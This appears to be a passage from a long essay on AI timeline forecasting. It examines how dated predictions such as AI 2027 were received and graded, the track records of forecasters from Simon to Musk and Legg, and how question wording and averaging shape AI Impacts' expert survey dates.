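AI 2027 got more attention than its team had expected but less of the discussion they wanted. Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the scenario, especially given how many people had noticed it. Some people submitted alternative scenarios, but these excited the team less than it had hoped. Several critics found real problems in the timelines model, and the team changed it as a result. Putting a year in the title may draw people into the discussion, but many of them will focus on whether the year is right.

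Dated forecasts give critics a claim to test, and some critics offer dates of their own. According to Voss, Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that AI progress would stall by 2027. Like the title of *AI 2027*, this prediction could soon embarrass its author, and it also needs an agreed definition of a stall.

Many of the headlines reported a changed date, saying that an expert "delays" a timeline or "pushes back" a deadline, or that the apocalypse "is postponed". A changed date makes a simple news story even when the forecaster has nothing else to announce, and the Guardian's version was easy enough to retell that outlets in at least four other countries ran it within days or weeks. Hassabis's move to an earlier date also made headlines, so these cases don't suggest that editors want only early dates. None of the outlets has shown whether a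 year in the headline brought it more readers.

### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of the year

Nobody published the *AI 2027* scenario without a year in the title, so its success doesn't show how much the year contributed. Any of several other factors might have mattered more. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in a dispute that the New York Times covered, and his 2021 predictions had held up well enough to impress many readers. The scenario ended with the possible death of nearly everyone. Alexander had a large following and promoted the scenario with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He also rewrote the text so effectively that Lifland thought he had probably contributed a great deal to its success.

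The group's quarterly updates allow a fairer comparison, because the same people published them on the same blog. The November update, with 2027 in its title, had 209 likes, compared with 165 for the April update and 118 for the August one, neither of which named an arrival year in its title. But the November update also announced by far the biggest change, from a group that had just become alarmed, and some posts may have had months to collect likes while others had only weeks. The figures are consistent with a year in the title attracting attention, but they would look much the same if only the news mattered.

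A proper test would show randomly chosen readers the same article under headlines with and without a year, then record how many opened it, how many shared it and what probability they thought the forecaster had given. Menon and Zhang's survey varied the date, but respondents could not choose what to read. Researchers could use the proposed test to measure both the attention a year attracts and the misunderstanding it causes, and so quantify the trade-off that Yudkowsky and Barak debated without such measurements.

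## What happened to past predictions with dates

People have attached dates to human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Skeptics often respond to a new date by citing old ones. How much the old dates count against a 2027 forecast depends on what the earlier forecasters claimed and why people still remember their predictions.

### Simon and Minsky

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". This set a deadline of 1985 and included manual work as well as thinking. Simon was predicting only what machines would be technically able to do, and he expected people to keep many jobs where they still had an economic advantage. Even so, the prediction failed, since no machine in 1985 could hold an ordinary conversation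 or clear a table.

Simon had already made a forecast with a shorter deadline and a much clearer test. In 1958, he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In 1968, the best programs played like club amateurs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 29 years after the deadline.

The best-known failed date comes from a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The reporter, Brad Darrach, had also checked the figure with other researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat wishful and asked for fifteen years.

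Minsky's 1967 book, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, is safer evidence than the disputed quotation. In it he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this less rash prediction was due in the 1990s, and it also failed.

### What the collections of predictions found

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to find out how forecasters in general have done. They used 257 public statements about AI, going back to 1950, collected by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year so that they could compare them.

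More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, which gives some support to the old joke that it is always twenty years away. The predictions came from different people in different decades, so they don't show that individuals kept moving their dates. The dates followed a similar pattern whether or not the forecaster was an expert, and whether or not the prediction had already failed.

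Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the suggestion that people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they expect to die. They compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' expected lifespans and found no such pattern.

In 2015, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, cleaned up and reanalyzed the same collection. It found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (−0.017). If people tended to predict that AI would arrive within their own lifetimes, older forecasters should have predicted shorter waits. Forecasts from before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, although the six from before 1980 were probably more optimistic.

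AI Impacts found that people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Armstrong and Sotala could have missed the first difference because they grouped all experts together. Both differences probably come from selection. Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to work on it and write about it, so published predictions will lean toward early dates even if each person is sincere.

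For each statement, AI Impacts recorded the last year in which the forecaster thought AI was less likely than not, and the first year in which they thought it was more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037. About half of the forecasts are therefore not yet due, so we can't yet know what share of the forecasters was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed and open dates has a similar weakness. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years away, so the failed group leaves out anyone who predicted 2050 at that time.

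### Elon Musk's successive dates

Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has named several dates for AI that is smarter than any person. In a July 2020 interview with the New York Times, he said he expected AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes two later statements. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026, he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level".

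Between those two, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of the year, and "no later than next year", according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026).

| Statement | Milestone | Due |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 |
| April 2024 | smarter than any one person, "probably" | end of 2025 |
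| January 2026 | smarter than any person, "might" | end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | the same, "no later than" | end of 2027 |
| August 2026 | superhuman at anything digital | end of 2027 |

The dates Musk gave in 2020 and 2024 have passed, and on an ordinary reading both predictions failed. Marcus counts the second as a miss and points out that AI systems still struggle to avoid making things up, which people can usually do. Musk didn't define "smarter" or name a judge in either case. Current systems have a breadth of knowledge that no single person can match, but this doesn't vindicate the 2024 prediction, because it was already true that April and so can't be what Musk was predicting.

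Musk's prediction for the end of 2026 comes due in about four weeks, and how to score it depends on the wording. Musk said "might". If he meant a 30% chance and the year ends without such a system, he would get a Brier score of 0.09, which is good. Mint's *Elon Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence by end of 2026* (2026) left out the "might" and quoted the prediction as "By the end of 2026, AI will surpass human intelligence", which it described as seven words, though it has ten. Someone who graded Mint's version would record a failure. Musk's firmer claim from Davos isn't due until the end of 2027.

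Marcus says Musk simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. That fairly describes the change between April 2024 and August 2026, but the August date matches the outer limit Musk had already given in January. The August milestone is also better defined than the earlier ones, because it covers all digital work and excludes physical work. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) lists coding, research, writing, legal work and design as examples. The prediction would be wrong if the best people still did even one digital job better than AI at the end of 2027.

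Musk has kept predicting that his other milestone, AI that exceeds all of humanity put together, is about five years away. In April 2024 he expected it in five years, or 2029. At Davos he said 2030 or 2031. *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he told The Economist "around five years", or about 2031. Consistent forecasts can have a date that recedes like this, but Musk hasn't given any probabilities, so nobody can tell whether his forecasts are consistent or he is just repeating the same figure.

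Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on both the 2024 and the 2026 predictions and got no answer. A bet would have required the two men to agree on a definition and a judge, which might have been more useful to everyone else than the outcome.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It described these systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This is a much better prediction than "AGI soon", but it doesn't specify what evidence would settle whether it came true.

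In the autumn of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out tests for Amodei's prediction of powerful AI. From Amodei's description, he inferred that such AI could do three things: run AI research without human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would count the prediction as false if AI systems obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027. He thought the first test would be the easiest to settle, at least for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait if a company didn't release its best system.

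Anthropic hadn't given a probability. Greenblatt noted that "we expect" sounds like more than 50% while other statements by Amodei sound more like 25%, and he settled on about 50% for Anthropic. His own figure was 6%. Powerful AI arriving in time is therefore more than eight times as likely under Anthropic's forecast as under Greenblatt's, while a miss is less than twice as likely under Greenblatt's (94% versus 50%). A miss would be rather weak evidence against Anthropic's judgment, and Greenblatt himself warned readers not to make too much of one.

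Greenblatt also wanted a way to check the prediction early. Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code sometime between June and September 2025. Greenblatt believed this hadn't come true, although the details were complicated, and he thought it was a poor measure anyway. AI probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed when they reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

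Greenblatt therefore worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027 and listed the milestones that should come first. Research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times as fast in June and about 5 times as fast in September. By December, AI would do research engineering almost entirely without people. He built this path by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length.

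The evidence for those months varies widely by source. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average coding speed-up of 4 times, ahead of Greenblatt's path. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's estimate was 2 times, behind that path. They also cited a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its method underestimated the figure. An early check can therefore be inconclusive if nobody can measure the quantity well.

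Greenblatt's main reason for doubt has held up less well than his tests. From METR's trend, he expected AI to complete software tasks of about three hours 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in May, more than half a year ahead of the trend Greenblatt used for his 6% estimate. Anyone who borrowed that estimate should have raised it since, but three-hour tasks are a long way from a Nobel Prize winner's work, so the result doesn't make Anthropic right.

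### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and a smaller goal of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026. In *US AI three year countdown*, Kuo saw this as a step down from talk of AGI within three years and thought the lower goal made the timeline more credible.

OpenAI declared the goal met in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026. It described the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

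Those interventions don't contradict the claim, since human interns need help too and OpenAI's definition includes human direction. A bigger problem is that OpenAI chose the target, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. Its managers could also put more people and computers on the work as the deadline approached, which an outside forecaster can't do. The announcement is decent evidence that the company can plan its own research a year ahead, but much weaker evidence about the 2028 goal, which would require the system to choose good research questions as well as carry out the work.

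### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has kept nearly the same date for longer than almost anyone. In June 2011, in written answers on the forum LessWrong, he gave a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. In December 2025, on Google DeepMind's podcast, he still gave a 50% chance by 2028 of what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

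He has described a way to judge it. The system would first have to match typical people on a large set of tasks. A team would then spend some months looking for any ordinary mental task it fails. If they found none, he would call the system AGI. Nobody has set up such a team, but the procedure is clearer than anything Musk has offered.

Legg's forecast must have changed even though his date, often praised for its stability, did not. Suppose that in 2011 his probability of AGI rose evenly from 10% by the end of 2018 to 50% by the end of 2028. That forecast gave a 38% chance of AGI by the end of 2025. Since AGI had not arrived by then, 62 points remained, and 12 of them fell in the next three years, which is a chance of about 19%. To say 50% at that point, he must have raised his estimate for those years well above what his original forecast implied. The change may well be justified, since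 he had seen fourteen years of progress in AI. Still, readers should treat the unchanged date as a sign that his forecast moved toward earlier dates, not that events have confirmed it.

At the end of 2011, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly taught itself. No single well-known system fitted that description by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato could chat, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it came in 2022 and didn't process sound. On a generous reading, the forecast was two or three years too early.

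### The State of AI Report's record

Most forecasters never go back to their old predictions, but the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, does so every year. Each edition ends with around ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded so far. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

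The record is hard to interpret because the predictions have no probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be poor for events Benaich thought nearly certain and excellent for events he thought had a one in five chance. He argues that most of the predictions were of unlikely events, such as a particular company being sold, and that anyone can score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

Some of the grades are also lenient. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for each grade, so readers can check them. A 2021 forecast required a small image-recognition model to match the best accuracy of the day, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The report counts it as a hit because of a Google model that met neither condition, reaching 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. A 2023 forecast that a large AI company would acquire a maker of inference chips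 became a hit after the next edition widened "acquires" to "acquires or builds", although the report states that it never edits the original wording. Another forecast required an AI-generated song to reach the top ten of an American chart or a Spotify hits list, and the reason given for that hit includes a song that reached number 27 in Germany. Counting these three forecasts as misses would lower the hit rate from 48% to 43%.

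Benaich reviewed his own misses and found that many of the predictions were early rather than wrong in substance. The 2018 report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China within a year. That was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. Predictions about AI companies and their products did best, while those about investment and geopolitics did worst.

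The October 2026 edition makes nine predictions, the last of which is "AGI 2027." with no definition. Lee reviewed all nine and judged this the only one nobody could grade. A year from now, one reader could say that AGI is already here and another that it is far off, and neither could prove the other wrong. Lee also suggests that the line may be more of a flourish for the report's tenth year than a measurement, and that since nobody agrees on a definition, omitting one may be more honest than choosing one that determines the answer.

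A better attempt in the same list weakens that defense. Another of the nine predictions is that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. Someone would still have to decide what counts as beating, but two people could at least design the contest. The report's 57% also gives little reason to trust its AGI forecast, because a good record on product launches and chart positions is weak evidence of an ability to predict an event that has never happened.

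Skeptics also grade their own predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct and predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027. Benaich's argument implies that such a record is easier to get by predicting that things won't happen. Marcus still deserves credit for writing his predictions down, and he would lose a good deal of credibility if AGI came next year.

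### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared the 2025 predictions in its *AI 2027* scenario with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace", where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. The headline figure was about 65%.

The results varied widely. The scenario predicted that coding agents would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score at that time was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Computing power grew mostly at the predicted pace.

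METR's time horizons were rising at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of the group's original model, but at only 66% of the pace predicted by the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

To see what a pace figure means, count from the start of April 2025, when the scenario came out. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. That period begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months take 21/0.65, or about 32, and the 33 months take about 51. The same division gives the other rows here:

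| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | start of December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

A gap of 25 percentage points in pace moves the end of the story by more than a year. The calculation also assumes that one multiplier applies to every part of the story, including parts that depend on events that hadn't happened yet. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. With that slowdown included, its model moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

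The result also depended on the averaging method. Averaging the categories gave 58–66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The second average is higher partly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because it considers the main uncertainty to be what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

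Critics argued that even 65% overstated progress, because benchmarks, revenue and data centers had raised the average while uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, had hardly moved. Its pace was only 17%. The scenario depends on uplift because AI gets from coding tools to superintelligence in a year by accelerating its own development. Building data centers on schedule therefore can't make up for a large delay in uplift.

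AI Futures Project replied that the 17% came mostly from a wrong starting point. It said it had assumed too much initial uplift when it wrote the scenario, before METR published its study showing that early-2025 tools slowed programmers down. Suppose it had expected uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.5 in 2025, and uplift really rose from 1.1 to 1.33. The real increase of 0.23 is slightly larger than the predicted 0.2. But measured from the assumed start of 1.3, uplift rose only 0.03, so the pace comes out at 15% of the prediction.

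Both sides have a point, because a single pace figure can't show both how fast uplift is growing and when it will reach some high level. The 17% isn't useful for judging how fast uplift is growing. But uplift's lower starting point matters for predicting when it will reach a high level, because it adds time even if growth is as fast as expected.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of its pace, with 75% as Kokotajlo's working figure. Some of the rise from 65% reflects real events, such as fast revenue growth, but some may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had done very badly. They also acknowledged misses that the average did not include. China had not merged its AI projects into one, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026, and a survey measure of how much the public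 cares about AI had not moved.

They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to estimate that AI's speedup of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. If that estimate holds up, the measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario is now ahead of it, and the projections were wrong to assume a constant pace.

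Outside readers had disagreed about the grades from the beginning. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an October forum post, concluded that the predictions for August had come true by the end of September, "weeks, not months" late. It counted a SWE-bench score of 82%, which depended on letting the model make many attempts in parallel and choosing the best. A commenter replied that even this score meant a gain of two points a month, but the scenario needed three.

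A month's delay is also large for a prediction made about four months ahead. Taking five months instead of four means progress ran at 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events predicted for January 2027 would slip to June, as the post's author calculated in the comments.

Another commenter made what may be the more important objection, that even a committed skeptic of *AI 2027* would probably not have been much further off about mid-2025 than the scenario was. A different reader said he disagreed with the scenario only from the start of 2027, when its AIs can do AI research without people. If believers and skeptics expected much the same from 2025, the scenario's accuracy about that year can't show which side is right about 2027.

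### What the archives leave out

Until AGI arrives, we can show that a predicted date was too early, but not that it was too late. Experts have made predictions that were too late about other tasks that computers have since mastered. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later.

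Selective memory adds to the imbalance. People quote Simon because he was important and very wrong. Researchers of the 1960s who thought AI would take a century had less reason to announce it, and nobody quotes them now. Armstrong and Sotala's collection is better than a list of anecdotes, but it also includes only people who chose to name a date in public.

When a forecast doesn't define its terms, whoever grades it later has to choose the definitions. A hostile judge can take Musk's "smarter than any human" to mean at everything, while a friendly one can accept a few subjects. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the same problem. It grades the 2024 essay of that name by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The scorecard lists his "AGI by 2027" as open and takes it to mean models that do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.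 But Aschenbrenner's essay only called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which could be true even if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

Failed dates are evidence about the people who gave them. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to have real insight, which would give each date a 40% chance of being right, or none, which would give each date a 5% chance. After five separate dates have failed, the probability that the forecaster has insight falls from 50% to about 9%, and the chance that the next date is right falls from 22.5% to about 8%. The reader should now mostly ignore this forecaster. Further failures wouldn't push the chance below 5%, because that is what the reader would believe without the forecaster.

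Chess shows that a run of failed predictions can reveal little about whether the predicted event will happen. Simon and Newell's date passed in 1968. That year, the Scottish master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. By then, anyone judging by past predictions alone would have seen twenty years of failure. Levy lost to the program Deep Thought in 1989, and Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997. Anticipating those defeats required looking at how well the programs were playing, because the old predictions contained no information about that.

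## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

A survey can reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date, unlike the collections of old predictions. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted for the 2016 survey responded. The early surveys went to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Since 2023, AI Impacts has invited authors from five conferences and a journal, about 20,000 people each time. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team writes to each author individually, calls the topic "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, sends many reminders, and pays participants, typically $50. The opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey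 on Progress in AI* (2022) estimates that the whole questionnaire takes 15 minutes and asks for "current best guesses".

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks for timelines in two ways. In the fixed-year form, respondents give the chance that AI will reach a milestone within each of several periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probability form, they give the number of years within which they think AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, get the first form throughout the survey, and the other half get the second. If people had settled probabilities in mind, the two groups' answers would produce much the same curve of probability over time.

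The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and cost. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from the 2023 survey. In the fixed-probability form, the median respondent put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. The times were twice as long in the fixed-year form, where the median respondent gave a 10% chance for 10 years and a 50% chance for 40 years.

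The gap remains after AI Impacts converts the answers into full probability curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years with the fixed-probability form and after 34 years with the fixed-year form. Respondents were randomly assigned a form, so this difference must come almost entirely from how the question was asked. The fixed-year form also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

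One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will, while asking for the chance by a fixed year lets respondents answer 0%. Some people resisted that suggestion. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do all human jobs, a few answers were so large that the mean wait for a 50% chance was 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70.

### From three numbers to a curve

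Each respondent supplies three points, but a combined forecast needs a probability for every year. AI Impacts therefore fits each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a smooth, skewed curve with two adjustable parameters that is often used for waiting times. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and its headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%. Because it pools both question forms, waits of 17 and 34 years become a single figure of 24 years, or 2047.

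A gamma curve has two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points a respondent gives. Adamczewski found one respondent who had answered 90% for a 150-year horizon, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

The averaging method matters more. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. Their average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. Averaging the odds geometrically gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second, because this method gives extreme answers much more weight. Adamczewski couldn't use it because many respondents had answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can decide the result.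 He used the median probability for each year instead, though he rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low".

### Every task or every job

A much larger gap appears when AI Impacts describes nearly the same event in different words. It asked some respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), which it defines as the point when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, it told respondents to consider only what is feasible and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

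In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain some of the delay, but hardly seven decades of it unless respondents thought a disruption very likely. The FAOL version first asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job may well give a later date than someone who has only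 read the words "every task". Thinking about specific jobs makes the FAOL answers more considered in one way, but it may also have made respondents dwell too much on the hard cases.

Most readers hear only about the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. AI Impacts had itself warned about this in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which described its HLMI figure as coming from "a complicated aggregate forecast" that was "biasedly" missing the FAOL answers.

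Adamczewski combined the two versions into one forecast, giving them equal weight. His median method gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, but few people who quote 2047 seem to object that it is also a compromise, between the fixed-year and fixed-probability forms of the question.

The early end of the 2023 forecast gets less attention. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and FAOL the same chance by 2037. So it is a misreading of the survey to cite 2047 as evidence that researchers ruled out an early arrival of AGI, especially since HLMI is a harder milestone than AGI.

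### The series up to December 2024

AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures in the last row come from the account in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year, HLMI | 50% year, FAOL |
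|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. AI Impacts added four publication venues to its survey in 2023, but authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the larger pool doesn't explain the jump. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may explain it.

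Forecasts for more specific tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, and the 50% dates for these tasks moved earlier by an average of one year. ChatGPT may have led researchers to conclude that one system could learn many kinds of work, which would affect their HLMI forecasts more than their forecasts for a task like folding laundry. Or HLMI forecasts may follow the mood of the field more closely because respondents have less to base them on.

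The 2042 figure appeared in the news in autumn 2026, but the researchers surveyed had answered before *AI 2027* came out and almost two years before METR's report on Anthropic. They would probably give an earlier date today, but the survey provides no way to calculate how much earlier.

In a more recent online poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and the poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. That standard is far easier to meet than beating people at every task for less money, so comparing these results with 2042 doesn't show how much researchers' opinions have changed.

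### What a survey's 50% year means

When a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The year 2047 is when the average of curves fitted to respondents' answers crosses 50%, so it's possible that no individual expert predicted it. None of the respondents has committed to that year, and AI Impacts keeps their answers anonymous, so none will have to defend them.

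A hypothetical survey shows how far such a date can be from anyone's opinion. Suppose 100 researchers belong to two camps. Each member of the early camp spreads their probability evenly over 2027–2036, at 10% a year, which puts their median date at the end of 2031. Each member of the late camp spreads it evenly over 2075–2124, at 2% a year, which puts their median at the end of 2099.

If 51 people are in the early camp, the average probability reaches 50% in the autumn of 2036. By then the early camp is almost certain that the machines have arrived, and the late camp is certain that they haven't. If two people then move to the late camp, the average is 49% at the end of 2036, stays there for 38 years, and passes 50% only at the end of 2075. A newspaper would report that experts had pushed their forecast back by 39 years, although 98 of the 100 hadn't changed their views. Taking the median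 probability for each year makes the jump larger, from 2031 to 2099, because the median always falls within the majority camp.

Opinion about FAOL is somewhat like the example. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The HLMI answers were also widely spread but did not split this way, so their 50% year is less fragile than the one in the example. In his combined forecast for 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

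Published charts can hide this disagreement. The narrow band around Grace and colleagues' combined curve shows how precisely they measured the average answer. They warn that the 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 band because more people took part, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

Some of the spread may come from the wording of the question rather than from disagreement. Adamczewski notes that if wording can double a person's answer, one could say that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable". Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two versions, so many would presumably have answered differently had they seen the other.

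Critics have also found answers that are hard to reconcile within one version. The median respondent in 2023 gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this senseless, arguing that a machine that beats people at everything by working in a completely different way won't beat them only slightly. The answers aren't strictly contradictory, since a machine could satisfy the HLMI definition by a small margin on its hardest tasks. But they suggest that many respondents hadn't thought through what HLMI would involve, which is understandable in a 15-minute survey.

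### Who answers

The choice of respondents can also affect the forecast date. A well-known earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had 170 respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of them had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. People who work on AGI may be inclined to expect it early. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed attendees at three AI conferences and found that those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

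AI Impacts avoids this by inviting every author it can reach from major general venues. But the leading AI companies publish less of their research there than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's report on the study. This may make the combined date too late. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found those in universities more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen to them, but they have also chosen to work at firms trying to build AGI, and many stand to profit if investors believe it is near.

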